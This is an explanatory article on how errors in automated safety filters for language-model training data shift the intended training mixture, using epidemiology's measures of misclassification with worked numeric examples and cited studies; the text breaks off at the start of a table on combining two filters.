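# How misclassification in automated data filters biases safety-relevant training mixtures

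## What do automated data filters do, and how are their errors counted?

A large language model learns from a training corpus, a collection of text that can contain hundreds of billions of words. Before training, developers run the corpus through data filters, which are programs that sort documents into classes, such as "describes work with dangerous viruses" or "contains abuse", so that developers can treat each class differently. Developers do some of this sorting for safety, to control how much hazardous, abusive or cautionary text the model learns from. The training mixture is the share of each kind of text in the corpus.

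Filters miss some documents they should catch and flag others they should leave alone, so the mixture a model receives never quite matches the one its developer intended. Most of the vocabulary for these errors comes from epidemiologists, who have studied this kind of mistake for decades because they too must sort people into sick and healthy, or exposed and unexposed, with imperfect tests and questionnaires.

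### Why developers filter for safety

The most discussed reason for filtering is to keep knowledge about weapons out of a model. This matters most for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and modify, because a developer cannot recall the copies. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) cite work in which several hundred steps of further training, or fewer, undid safeguards that developers had added after training. To stop models from learning the material in the first place, they removed text about biology that could bear on biological weapons and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on the remainder. These models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject.

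In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI similarly removed cyberattack-related material from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) in The Next Web. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model 81%, and the older Kimi K3 33.3%. Moonshot kept general coding skills, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), so the released model's 81% could come from documents the filter missed, ordinary programming ability, or both.

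Filtering toxic and private text is an older and more routine practice. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, lists filtering sexual content and scrubbing sensitive personal information across all pretraining data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, observe that most leading laboratories run some basic filtering as part of their safety work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes filtering as effective against some undesired capabilities and lists cost, filtering errors and damage to data quality as the main difficulties.

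A developer may also want a fixed amount of some kind of text. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) made examples of refusing harmful requests about 10% of the data with which they taught their models to follow instructions. O'Brien and colleagues worried that their filter would remove ordinary science along with the hazardous part. They replaced what it removed with documents that a keyword search had marked as suspect and a second, more careful classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text roughly where it had been. In cases like this one, developers use the filter to measure the mixture as well as to remove documents from it. Maini and colleagues also want every published dataset to carry a "report card" showing how its documents score for safety, and any such card will include the errors of the classifier that produced the scores.

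### Remove, tag or route

Once a filter has labelled a document, the developer can do three things with the label. The simplest is to remove the document. In their stricter setting, O'Brien and colleagues removed 8.42% of the documents in their main corpus. Developers can also remove smaller pieces of text. Rathi and Radford label single tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads, so a page on another subject that contains one medical sentence loses only that sentence. They either hide the unwanted tokens behind a placeholder or leave them visible but prevent the model from learning from them.

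Tagging keeps the document and marks it. Maini and colleagues insert a marker meaning "potentially unsafe content" at random positions in each unsafe passage, amounting to 5% of the passage's length. The model learns to associate the marker with unsafe text. During generation, a search procedure looks one token ahead and discards the half of the candidate continuations most likely to be followed by the marker.

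Routing handles flagged text separately. In the same project, every document has a safety score from 0 (harmless) to 5. Another language model rewrites text scored 1 to 3 with context and warnings, while text scored 4 or 5 is used to create dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request. SGTM, the method in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), sends flagged text to a reserved portion of the model's parameters, which the developer sets to zero after training. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combines removal with routing, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. It ranks documents by medical content and removes them from the top down until 20% of the corpus's tokens are gone. Once every 50 training steps, it then uses documents from the top 5% in a step that makes the model worse at predicting them.

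The effect of a filter's mistake depends on how the flag is used. If flagged pages are removed, a harmless page with a false flag disappears from the corpus. If they are tagged, the page stays but carries a false warning. In Glarou and Jaggi's setup, the model actively unlearns a harmless page that lands in the top 5%. A hazardous page that the filter fails to flag usually stays in the corpus, and the model trains on it like any other page.

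### From a score to a label

Training corpora are too large for a person to read in full. The main corpus used by O'Brien and colleagues held 409,935,485 documents. At one minute per document, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 3,400 years to read it.

Large language models process text faster, but running them at this scale is also expensive. Rathi and Radford used the internal activations of a 9-billion-parameter model to decide which tokens were medical. They judged it prohibitively expensive to run that model on all the data, so they used it to label a sample and trained a 224-million-parameter classifier to reproduce the labels. Usually, an expensive method labels thousands of documents, and a cheaper classifier trained on those labels handles the rest.

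O'Brien and colleagues further reduced the computation their filter needed by splitting it into two stages. The first searches the text for 6,178 technical terms, from "filoviruses" to "phage library". In the main corpus, 91.58% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. In the full version of the pipeline, the rest go to a small text classifier, which the researchers trained on 198,184 labelled documents. The second stage is there because a keyword's meaning can depend on the words around it. Rathi and Radford give the example of "virus", which may belong to virology or to computer security. Running both stages over all the data added only 0.83% to the computation that training required.

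A classifier of this sort gives each document a score, often between 0 and 1, and the developer picks a threshold above which a document counts as flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more of the unwanted documents but also flags more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse. Because the scores don't perfectly separate the two classes on real text, no threshold eliminates both kinds of error.

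Developers choose the threshold in different ways. O'Brien and colleagues preferred false alarms to misses, so they set a very low threshold of 0.0105. Their classifier reads long documents in chunks and flags the whole document if any chunk scores above that threshold. This flagged about 5% of documents in the data for the final phase of training. Maini and colleagues also favor false alarms over misses, but they do so by running two classifiers and keeping the higher score.

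Rathi and Radford instead chose the threshold that maximised F1, a score that combines the share of unwanted text the filter catches with the share of its flags that are correct. They also tested lower thresholds, which catch more unwanted text but also wrongly flag more text. Glarou and Jaggi set a budget, choosing the threshold so that the filter flagged 20% of all tokens. A budget is simple to apply, but it doesn't depend on how much unwanted text the corpus contains. If only 1% of a corpus were unwanted, at least 19 of every 20 tokens flagged under a 20% budget would be harmless.

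### The running example

Counting a filter's errors requires knowing each document's true class and its label. The true class is whether the document is a target document, meaning one that belongs to the class the filter is meant to find. The label is whether the filter flagged it. The following sections use an invented example: a corpus of 1,000,000 documents, of which 1% are target documents, and a filter that flags 90% of the target documents and leaves 95% of the others unflagged.

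| True class | Flagged | Unflagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target documents | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Non-target documents | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 58,500 | 941,500 | 1,000,000 |

Five measures come out of this table:

- **Prevalence** is the true share of target documents in the corpus: 10,000 of 1,000,000, or 1%.
- **Sensitivity**, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of target documents that the filter flags: 9,000 of 10,000, or 90%.
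- **Specificity** is the share of non-target documents that the filter leaves unflagged: 940,500 of 990,000, or 95%.
- **Precision**, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged documents that are target documents: 9,000 of 58,500, or 15.4%.
- **Negative predictive value** is the share of unflagged documents that are not target documents: 940,500 of 941,500, or 99.89%.

Sensitivity and specificity are calculated along the rows, as the share of each true class that the filter labels correctly. Precision and negative predictive value are calculated down the columns, as the share of each label that is correct. These measures are easy to confuse, which can lead a developer to overestimate how many flags are right. In this example, about 85% of the flags are wrong even though the filter is 90% sensitive and 95% specific. A developer who removes the flagged documents discards 5.5 harmless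 ones for every target document.

The filter still reduces the harmful share of the data from 1% to 0.106%, which represents the 1,000 harmful documents it missed. Its negative predictive value of 99.89% makes it look more effective than it is, because 99% of documents were harmless before any filtering. Overall accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct, is misleading here because this filter scores 94.95%, while a filter that flagged nothing would score 99%.

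All of these figures assume that someone knows the true class. In practice, researchers rely on a reference standard, a more careful labelling by experts or a stronger model, which can itself be wrong. The definition of the class may also not match what researchers want to remove. Rathi and Radford's classifier is designed to detect text that contains medical knowledge, but they want to remove text that makes a model better at medicine. They concede that the two overlap but are not the same.

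### Why precision depends on the corpus

Suppose the same filter, with the same sensitivity and specificity, runs over other corpora that also hold 1,000,000 documents each, but in which target documents are more common or rarer.

| Prevalence | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | Missed documents | Target share of what is kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90,000 | 45,000 | 66.7% | 10,000 | 1.156% |
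| 1% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15.4% | 1,000 | 0.106% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% | 100 | 0.011% |

The correct flags shrink in step with prevalence. The false flags hardly move, since they come from the non-target documents, which make up nearly the whole corpus in every row. At a prevalence of 0.1%, fewer than one flag in fifty is right, although nothing about the filter has changed. In general:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

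The arithmetic is easier to follow in odds. At a prevalence of 1%, the odds that a document is a target are 1 to 99 before filtering. A flag multiplies those odds by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), here 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, which gives 18 to 99, or a probability of 15.4%. The absence of a flag divides the original odds by specificity / (1 − sensitivity), here 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5. Both factors depend on the filter and not on the prevalence, which is a property of the corpus.

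For rare classes, then, precision depends mostly on specificity. In the running example, raising sensitivity from 90% to 99% lifts precision only from 15.4% to 16.7%, while raising specificity from 95% to 99% instead lifts it to 47.6%. A related asymmetry occurs in vaccine studies when records misstate who has been vaccinated. According to *Bias due to differential and non-differential disease- and exposure misclassification*, imperfect specificity then distorts the estimated vaccine effect most when few people are vaccinated, and imperfect sensitivity distorts it most when the majority are.

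Safety filters usually target rare content, so a precision figure means little without the prevalence at which it was measured. The same is true of published accuracies when the test set has a higher proportion of target documents than the corpus.

### Errors that depend on something else

The running example gives every target document the same 90% chance of being flagged, but real filters may be more accurate on some kinds of text than on others. Epidemiologists call misclassification nondifferential when error rates are the same across groups and differential when they vary.

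Misclassification is nondifferential when error rates depend only on a document's true class, so sensitivity and specificity are the same across dialects, topics and sources. Rathi and Radford flipped their classifier's labels at random with a fixed probability to see how much harm such errors would do.

Misclassification is differential when error rates also depend on another variable of interest, such as dialect, topic or outcome. O'Brien and colleagues' expert labels for their classifier came almost entirely from scientific papers, so a classifier trained only on those labels might catch a hazardous method in a journal article but miss it in a lecture transcript, news story or exam question.

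The researchers saw this risk and had a language model rewrite the papers as lectures, exams and articles, so that the classifier would get some training on other genres. Let X be the true class, X* the label and Y the other variable, in notation close to that of *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio*. Errors are nondifferential if P(X* = 1 | X = 1, Y) = P(X* = 1 | X = 1) and P(X* = 0 | X = 0, Y) = P(X* = 0 | X = 0), and differential if either equation fails.

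The two look the same in a table that pools all documents. Suppose that half of the 10,000 target documents in the running example are scientific papers and half are other documents, such as lectures and news stories, and that the filter catches 98% of the papers and 82% of the rest. It misses 100 papers and 900 other documents. The total is still 1,000, sensitivity is still 90%, and every cell of the table is unchanged. But documents other than papers now make up 90% of the hazardous documents left in the corpus, up from half before filtering.

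## What does epidemiology say classification errors do to a comparison?

Epidemiologists usually count things to compare them. To find out whether a pesticide causes cancer, they might count how many people with cancer had used it and how many without cancer had. Both counts contain mistakes, which can hide a real difference, exaggerate it or create a false one. The effect depends largely on whether the mistakes are equally common in the two groups.

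In *Misclassification in 2 × 2 Tables* (1954), the statistician Bross described a situation similar to data filtering. Researchers running a large mental health survey can rarely afford a psychiatric diagnosis for every respondent. They might instead build a questionnaire scale from a subsample of people with and without problems, then classify everyone by whether they score above or below a cut-off. Bross expected this to misclassify appreciable numbers of people in both directions, and showed that ignoring such errors can badly bias a comparison of proportions.

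### A worked example

In a case-control study, researchers recruit people who have a disease (cases) and people who do not (controls), then find out how many in each group had the exposure, meaning the suspected cause. They summarise the result as an odds ratio, the odds of exposure among cases divided by the odds among controls. An odds ratio of 1, called the null value, means exposure and disease are unrelated. Bias toward the null pulls the estimate closer to 1.

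Suppose 400 of 1,000 cases and 200 of 1,000 controls had the exposure. The odds of exposure are 400/600 among cases and 200/800 among controls, so the true odds ratio is 2.67.

The researchers don't know these numbers, so they estimate exposure with a questionnaire that has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in both groups. Among the cases, it correctly identifies 320 of the 400 exposed people and wrongly counts 60 of the 600 unexposed as exposed, for a total of 380. Among the controls, it correctly identifies 160 of the 200 exposed and wrongly counts 80 of the 800 unexposed, for a total of 240. The observed odds ratio is (380/620) / (240/760), or 1.94.

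The other rows of this table change one error rate in one group and keep the rest at 80% and 90%.

| Questionnaire | Cases counted as exposed | Controls counted as exposed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 400 | 200 | 2.67 |
| Same errors in both groups | 380 | 240 | 1.94 |
| Sensitivity 50% in controls | 380 | 180 | 2.79 |
| Sensitivity 50% in cases | 260 | 240 | 1.11 |
| Specificity 97% in controls | 380 | 184 | 2.72 |

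Recall bias can cause lower sensitivity in controls. IARC's *Information bias*, a chapter from the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, gives the example of pesticide spray drifting over from a neighbouring farm. People with cancer may remember it because they have been searching for a cause, while healthy people may have forgotten. The comparison is then wrong even though the cases report accurately. Stigma around an exposure can instead make cases less accurate than controls, and in the table this nearly erases a real association.

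In the last row, a much smaller gap of seven percentage points in specificity pushes the estimate above the true value. Sensitivity in the controls would have to fall from 80% to about 53% to do the same. Specificity has the larger effect because it applies to the 800 unexposed controls, while sensitivity applies only to the 200 exposed ones. *The Effects of Misclassification on the Bias in the Difference Between Two Proportions* (Goldberg, 1975) likewise attributed most of the bias in such tables to false-positive rates, especially to differences in those rates between the groups.

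### Why equal errors shrink a difference

When the error rates are the same in both groups, a short proof shows why the observed difference is too small. Let p be the true share of a group that is exposed and p* the share that the questionnaire counts as exposed. The second share consists of exposed people it correctly identifies and unexposed people it wrongly includes:

p* = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

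Collecting the terms in p gives:

p* = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × p

The first term is the same for cases (group 1) and controls (group 0), so it cancels when one share is subtracted from the other:

p*₁ − p*₀ = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × (p₁ − p₀)

In the example, the factor is 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7, so a true difference of 20 percentage points appears as 14. The factor can't exceed 1, so the difference can't grow. It is positive as long as the questionnaire is more likely to count an exposed person as exposed than an unexposed one. If the factor is zero, the answers carry no information about exposure, and if it is negative, the measured difference has the wrong sign.

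The odds ratio shrinks too. It is the product of two ratios, p₁/p₀ and (1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁). If the factor is positive, misclassification multiplies the top and bottom of each ratio by that factor and then adds the same non-negative amount to both. This amount is the false-positive rate in the first ratio and the false-negative rate in the second. Adding the same amount to two unequal numbers brings their ratio closer to 1. Here the first ratio falls from 2 to 1.58 and the second from 1.33 to 1.23, so the odds ratio falls to 1.94.

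In *Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies* (1968), Gullen, Bearman and Johnson extended the formula for the observed difference in disease rates to studies that misclassify both the exposure and the disease. They credited the original formula to 1956 work by Rubin and colleagues. If half the people are exposed and every error rate is 10%, the observed difference is 64% of the true one. They took "some comfort" in the result because under their assumptions, including that errors in the two variables were independent of each other, misclassification could weaken a finding but never inflate it. They guessed, wrongly, that this would also hold with more than two categories.

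As in the vaccine studies, the damage from each kind of error depends on how common the exposure is. In *Proper interpretation of non-differential misclassification effects*, Jurek, Greenland and colleagues (2005) simulated studies in which exposure doubled the risk of disease, giving a true risk ratio (risk among the exposed divided by risk among the unexposed) of 2. When 10% of people were exposed and 10% of unexposed people fell ill, classifying exposure with 80% sensitivity and perfect specificity gave an average estimate of 1.95, while 80% specificity and perfect sensitivity gave 1.36. When half the people were exposed, the average estimate was 1.71 with 80% sensitivity and 1.83 with 80% specificity.

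### Errors that only look equal

The proof requires identical error rates in both groups. Researchers often assume this when they measure exposure before anyone knows who will fall ill. van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, list this assumption among five myths about measurement error. Their counterexample is a study that asks healthy people about their family history of a disease. People with many affected relatives may remember that history better and are also more likely to develop the disease. Sensitivity is then higher among future cases, even though nobody knew the outcome when answering.

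Anything that affects both the accuracy of the measurement and the outcome can make errors differential. Hempenius, Groenwold and colleagues (2021), in *Drug exposure misclassification in pharmacoepidemiology*, constructed a population in which a drug had no effect and half of the patients had a risk factor that doubled their chance of the outcome. When 20% of drug use was recorded wrongly in one half and 40% in the other, the risk ratio was 0.95, as though the drug were slightly protective. That is a small bias for a twofold gap in error, and the researchers concluded that such gaps must be fairly large to matter clinically. The specificity row in the case-control table is less reassuring, so the size of the gap alone doesn't determine whether the bias matters.

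### More than two categories

Suppose a study sorts people into no, low and high exposure, with 1,000 people in each category and true risks of 5%, 10% and 40%. Its only error is to put 30% of highly exposed people in the wrong category. This error is nondifferential because its rate is the same for people who fall ill and people who don't.

| | Risk, no exposure | Risk, low exposure | Risk, high exposure |
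|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 5% | 10% | 40% |
| 30% of high counted as low | 5% | 16.9% | 40% |
| 30% of high counted as none | 13.1% | 10% | 40% |

In the middle row, the 300 misplaced high-risk people raise the risk in the low category, so low exposure appears to multiply risk by 3.4, although the true factor is 2. In the bottom row, the same people raise the risk in the comparison group, so low exposure appears to protect against the disease.

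The proof breaks down with three categories because it relies on a single factor, and each category can receive a different mix of people from the other two. *Does nondifferential misclassification of exposure always bias a true effect toward the null value?* (Dosemeci, Wacholder and Lubin, 1990) gives examples of both distortions, including some in which the whole trend reversed and more exposure seemed to mean less disease. *When will nondifferential misclassification of an exposure preserve the direction of a trend?* (Weinberg, Umbach and Greenland, 1994) shows that the trend cannot reverse if the risk and the average measured exposure each move in one direction as true exposure increases. With scores of 0, 1 and 2 for the three categories, both error patterns in the table meet this condition, so the overall trend still points upward even where the estimate for low exposure has the wrong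 sign.

The same problem arises when a study compares two exposures with each other, because "neither" is a third category. Hempenius and colleagues simulated two drugs that each doubled the risk of an outcome, so the true ratio between them was 1. Patients failed to take one drug 20% of the time and the other 40% of the time, regardless of outcome, which made the ratio appear to be 0.89.

### What merging categories does

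Merging the categories back into two looks like a way to restore the simple rule, but it can make nondifferential errors differential.

In another hypothetical case with the same 3,000 people, the questionnaire detects 95% of high exposures but only 60% of low ones, whether or not the person is ill, and never counts an unexposed person as exposed. Researchers then merge low and high exposure into one category, "exposed". Among exposed people who fell ill, 100 had low exposure and 400 had high, so the questionnaire detects 60 + 380 = 440 of 500, a sensitivity of 88%. Among exposed people who stayed healthy, 900 had low exposure and 600 had high, so it detects 540 + 570 = 1,110 of 1,500, a sensitivity of 74%.

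Sensitivity now depends on the outcome, although the questionnaire has not changed. High exposure is easier to detect and causes more disease, so most of the exposed people who fall ill are easy to detect. The true difference in exposure between ill and healthy people is 29.7 percentage points (90.9% against 61.2%). The observed difference is larger, at 34.7 points, which nondifferential errors in two categories could not produce. The odds ratio still falls, from 6.3 to 4.8, so the direction of the bias can depend on which measure a researcher reports.

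According to IARC's chapter, cutting a continuous measurement into categories can cause the same problem when the risk depends on the continuous exposure and not just on the category.

### Errors that fall on the same items

A study may also measure two things badly at once. Errors are dependent when a mistake in one measurement makes a mistake in the other more or less likely for the same person. Van Smeden and colleagues give the example of people who misreport both how much they exercise and how much they weigh. With X and Y for the true values and X* and Y* for the measured ones, errors are independent if

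P(X*, Y* | X, Y) = P(X* | X, Y) × P(Y* | X, Y)

and dependent otherwise, as *A weighting method for simultaneous adjustment for confounding and joint exposure-outcome misclassifications* sets out. Differential errors depend on the other variable's true value, whereas dependent errors go along with the other variable's error. A study can have either without the other.

Dependent errors can create an association between unrelated variables. Suppose that 20% of 10,000 people are exposed and 10% are ill, and that exposure and illness are unrelated, so 200 people are both. One person in twenty ticks "yes" to every question regardless of the truth. Each question then has perfect sensitivity and 95% specificity, and those rates don't depend on the true answer to the other question. But all 500 people who always tick "yes" are counted as exposed and ill, so that cell grows from 200 to 690 and the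 odds ratio rises from 1 to 3.6. If each question had received the same number of false answers independently, the expected difference would have stayed at zero, as the proof shows.

*Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* (Cooper, Powers and colleagues, 2026) still lists this among the notable exceptions to the rule, using the example of people who report both their exposure and their illness on one questionnaire.

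### A confounder measured with error

A confounder is a third variable that affects the outcome and is also associated with the exposure. Smoking, for example, would confound a study of coffee and lung disease if smokers drank more coffee. Researchers usually deal with a confounder by making the comparison separately within each group, in this case smokers and non-smokers. Errors in recording the confounder undermine this method, even if the exposure data are perfect.

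Suppose coffee has no effect on a disease that 20% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers get. Of 1,000 smokers, 800 drink coffee, and of 1,000 non-smokers, 200 do. If one smoker in five claims not to smoke, the group recorded as non-smokers includes 200 smokers, 160 of whom drink coffee. In that group, 10% of coffee drinkers (36 of 360) get the disease, compared with 2.9% of the others (24 of 840), so coffee appears to multiply the risk by 3.5.

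The direction of this bias depends on how the variables are related. In simulations from *The impact of imprecisely measured covariates on estimating gene-environment interactions*, measurement error in a confounder biased the estimated effect of the exposure away from the null when the confounder and exposure were positively correlated and affected the outcome in the same direction.

### Chance in a single study

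Bias is the average error over many repetitions of a study. The error in a single study also depends on chance, including which people the questionnaire happens to misclassify.

Jurek and colleagues simulated a study of 10,000 people 10,000 times. Half the people were exposed, the true risk ratio was 1.5, the baseline risk was 1%, and sensitivity and specificity were both 80%. The average estimate was 1.28, as the rule predicts, but 19% of the estimates were above 1.5 and 9% were below 1. With a baseline risk of 10%, which produces many more cases, almost no estimates were above 1.5.

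Some of those overestimates would have occurred even with perfect exposure data. In *Things Don't Always Go as Expected*, Whitcomb and Naimi (2020) isolated the effect of misclassification by analysing each simulated study twice, once with the true exposures and once with the measured ones. At 95% sensitivity and perfect specificity, misclassification raised the estimate in 46% of studies, although the average estimate fell from 1.99 to 1.98. Severe misclassification lowered the estimate in nearly every study.

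A larger sample reduces random error but not the bias, so an estimate from a corpus of millions of documents can be very precise and still be wrong.

### The same terms for data filters

The definitions apply to anything that an imperfect instrument sorts into classes, so they carry over to documents.

| Epidemiology | Data filtering |
|---|---|
| Person | Document |
| True exposure | True class, such as hazardous or not |
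| Measured exposure | Filter label |
| Disease or other outcome | Another attribute of the document, or the behaviour of the trained model |
| Confounder | A property related to both, such as the document's source |

*Statistical inference for association studies in the presence of binary outcome misclassification* (Hochstedler Webb and Wells, 2024) discusses programs that extract a patient's disease status from medical records. It models such labels as misclassified variables whose error rates can depend on the patient's characteristics, and connects them to what machine learning researchers call noisy labels.

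The running example has a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 95% and a prevalence of 1%. Suppose that 20% of target documents and 10% of other documents come from online forums, and that the error rates are the same for forum pages as for other pages. A researcher would then find that 11.5% of flagged documents and 10.0% of unflagged documents come from forums. The twofold difference almost disappears because most flagged documents are false positives.

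The researcher could reverse the comparison and measure how common target documents are on forums and elsewhere. The true shares are 1.98% and 0.89%, and the filter flags 6.68% and 5.76%. The difference in percentage points shrinks to 85% of its true size, which matches the proof (0.90 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.85). The ratio drops from 2.2 to 1.16 because false flags inflate both shares. A filter with no false flags would preserve the ratio, because it would flag 90% of the true share in both places. CTSpedia's *Measurement Bias* notes the same exception for studies that measure an outcome with perfect specificity.

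IARC therefore advises favouring specificity over sensitivity when an exposure is rare. O'Brien and colleagues favoured sensitivity when selecting text to remove, and labels produced that way are poorly suited to comparing flagged documents with unflagged ones.

These figures all assume equal error rates. If specificity on forum pages were 90% instead of 95%, the filter would flag 11.6% of them. Forums would then appear to hold twice the share of hazardous text found elsewhere, with a gap of 5.8 percentage points where the true gap is 1.1. Running the filter before training doesn't prevent unequal error rates, for the same reason that asking about family history in advance doesn't. The model's later behaviour can't influence the filter's errors, but the filter's accuracy can still vary with genre or dialect, and these may also affect how the model behaves.

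The exceptions also apply here. Maini and colleagues score documents from 0 to 5 for safety. If a developer merges such scores into "safe" and "unsafe", the resulting label may identify explicit instructions more reliably than passing mentions. If the explicit documents also have more effect on the model, the merged label has differential errors. Errors may be dependent when one language model both labels the training documents and grades the trained model's answers, because its errors about a subject can affect both the labels and the grades.

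The table suits model behaviour less well than it suits a document attribute, because a model learns from the whole corpus. Researchers therefore have to compare models trained on different mixtures. *Bias magnification in ecologic studies* reports that in comparisons between groups, nondifferential errors in a two-category exposure bias the result away from the null.

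## How do filter errors change what is in the training mixture?

How a filter's errors change the mixture depends on what the developer does with flagged documents and which documents the errors affect. If error rates are the same for all kinds of text, the change can be calculated from the filter's sensitivity and specificity and the prevalence of the content it targets. But if they vary, the corpus can lose much of one kind of text with little effect on the filter's overall error rates.

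### Removing the flagged documents

After removal, the corpus consists of the target documents that the filter missed and the other documents that it left alone. The target share of what remains is

share left = (1 − sensitivity) × prevalence / [(1 − sensitivity) × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence)]

The share of target documents in the filtered mixture equals 1 minus the negative predictive value, or 0.106% in the running example. For a rare class, this share depends mostly on sensitivity. Raising sensitivity from 90% to 99% cuts it to 0.011%. Lowering specificity from 95% to 50% roughly doubles it, to 0.20%, because the filter still misses 1,000 target documents but now discards half of the harmless text, which leaves a smaller mixture.

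Nondifferential errors leave the make-up within each true class unchanged. Let Z be any attribute of a document, such as coming from a forum. The filter keeps the same fraction of harmless forum pages as of other harmless pages, and that fraction is the specificity, so it cancels:

P(Z | non-target, kept) = specificity × P(Z | non-target) / specificity = P(Z | non-target)

The same holds for target documents, with 1 − sensitivity in place of specificity. In the earlier example, 20% of target documents and 10% of other documents came from forums. After removal, 200 of the 1,000 remaining target documents and 94,050 of the 940,500 remaining other documents came from forums, so the shares are still 20% and 10%.

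The forum share of the whole corpus falls slightly, from 10.10% to 10.01%, because forums held more of the class that the filter removes. A perfect filter would lower it to 10.00%. A group can therefore lose text even when error rates are equal across groups. The share of a group's text that a filter removes depends on both the prevalence of the target class in that group and the filter's error rates, by the same formula that gives the share of people a questionnaire counts as exposed. An audit that reports only removal rates can't distinguish a group whose text is wrongly flagged more often from a group whose text contains more of the target class. Several of the audits below have this problem.

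### Setting a share by label

Developers also use labels to decide how much of each kind of text to include. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, describes sorting web text into 24 topics with a classifier that needs little compute, and using a procedure called Olmix to choose what percentage of the mixture each topic or source should supply.

Suppose a developer wants more of some rare kind of text, such as careful discussion of a particular risk, and has a filter for it with the error rates of the running example. If a fraction q of the mixture comes from flagged documents and the rest from unflagged ones, then

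true share = q × precision + (1 − q) × (1 − negative predictive value)

With q at 10%, the target share of the mixture is 0.10 × 15.4% + 0.90 × 0.106%, or 1.6%. The developer describes this mixture as 10% target text, but 8.5% of it is documents that the filter mistook for the target.

Slightly increasing the share of flagged documents won't fix this. To reach a true share of 10%, the developer would have to draw about 65% of the mixture from flagged documents, and the corpus only has enough of them for a mixture of about 90,000 documents without repeats. No choice of q can raise the true share above the filter's precision, 15.4%.

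Because precision depends on prevalence, the same recipe gives different mixtures on different corpora:

| Prevalence in the corpus | Precision | True share at a nominal 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66.7% | 7.7% |
| 1% | 15.4% | 1.6% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.19% |

A fixed removal budget, like Glarou and Jaggi's, can also produce different error rates in different languages, even if the classifier makes no ranking mistakes. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open multilingual model, scored web pages for toxicity in nine languages and removed the highest-scoring 5% in each. Suppose the classifier ranked every toxic page above every harmless one, and that 1% of pages were toxic in one language and 8% in another. In the first language, the cut would remove every toxic page, along with four harmless pages for each toxic one. In the second, it would remove no harmless pages but leave three of every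 eight toxic ones, which would then make up 3.2% of the remaining pages.

### When harmless text on dangerous subjects draws more flags

Some harmless text, such as news reports about attacks, pages on suicide prevention and lectures on laboratory safety, shares vocabulary with the material that a safety filter is meant to detect. Suppose that 5% of the harmless text in the running example discusses dangers responsibly, and that the filter's specificity is 60% for that text and 97% for the rest.

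| Harmless text | Documents | Specificity | Documents kept | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible discussion of dangers | 49,500 | 60% | 29,700 | 5.0% | 3.15% |
| Everything else | 940,500 | 97% | 912,285 | 95.0% | 96.85% |
| Total | 990,000 | 95.15% | 941,985 | 100% | 100% |

Overall specificity is still about 95%, so a developer who checked only that figure would see the same filter as before. But the filter has discarded 40% of the responsible discussion, and that text accounts for 41% of all false flags. For a kind of text that makes up a fraction r of the harmless class, the general formula is

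share after = r × its specificity / overall specificity

which here gives 0.05 × 0.60 / 0.9515, or 3.15%.

The 5% is realistic. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala et al., 2025) divides web pages into safe, "topical" (discussing a harm without promoting it) and toxic. In the web corpora analysed, 3.4% to 10.6% of pages were topical and 2.1% to 4.1% were toxic, so the web may contain more topical pages than toxic ones. The paper also introduces HarmFormer, a filter trained to tell the classes apart. Most of its false positives were pages that reported an incident of hate or violence without endorsing it. The paper doesn't give a specificity for such pages, so the 60% in the table remains an assumption.

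HarmFormer's sensitivity also varied by subject. It caught 88% of both toxic sexual content and content promoting self-harm, 75% of content promoting illegal activity, 57% of misinformation and other ideological harm, and 44% of hate and violence. If a corpus held equal amounts of toxic sexual content and of hate and violence, removal at those rates would leave 12% of the former and 56% of the latter, raising hate and violence from 50% to 82% of the two categories' combined total.

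These figures measure agreement with a language model's labels. When Mendu and colleagues compared that model with human experts on 491 pages, it identified only 61% of the toxic hate and violence, so its labels were weak on one of the subjects where the filter did worst.

### Combining two filters

A developer may run two filters over the same corpus and combine their flags. Under an "either" rule, a document is flagged if at least one filter flags it, as when Maini and colleagues kept the higher of two scores. Under a "both" rule, it is flagged only if both filters flag it, as in the two-stage biology filter of O'Brien and colleagues.

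Suppose each filter misses 5% of target documents. The chance that both miss the same one is

P(both miss) = (1 − sensitivity₁) × (1 − sensitivity₂) + covariance

as in the model of two medical tests in *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test*. The covariance measures how much more often the misses coincide than chance would produce. If the errors are independent, it is zero and the pair misses 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If the two filters miss exactly the same documents, it is 4.75 percentage points and the pair misses 5%, so the second filter adds nothing.

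Under the both rule, the pair misses a target document whenever either filter misses it. If each filter misses 5% of target documents, the pair misses 9.75% when their errors are independent and 5% when they miss the same documents. The pair's miss rate can't exceed the sum of the two filters' miss rates, here 10%. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives this bound for pairs of medical tests.

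False flags follow the opposite pattern. If each filter also wrongly flags 5% of harmless documents, the counts for the running corpus are:

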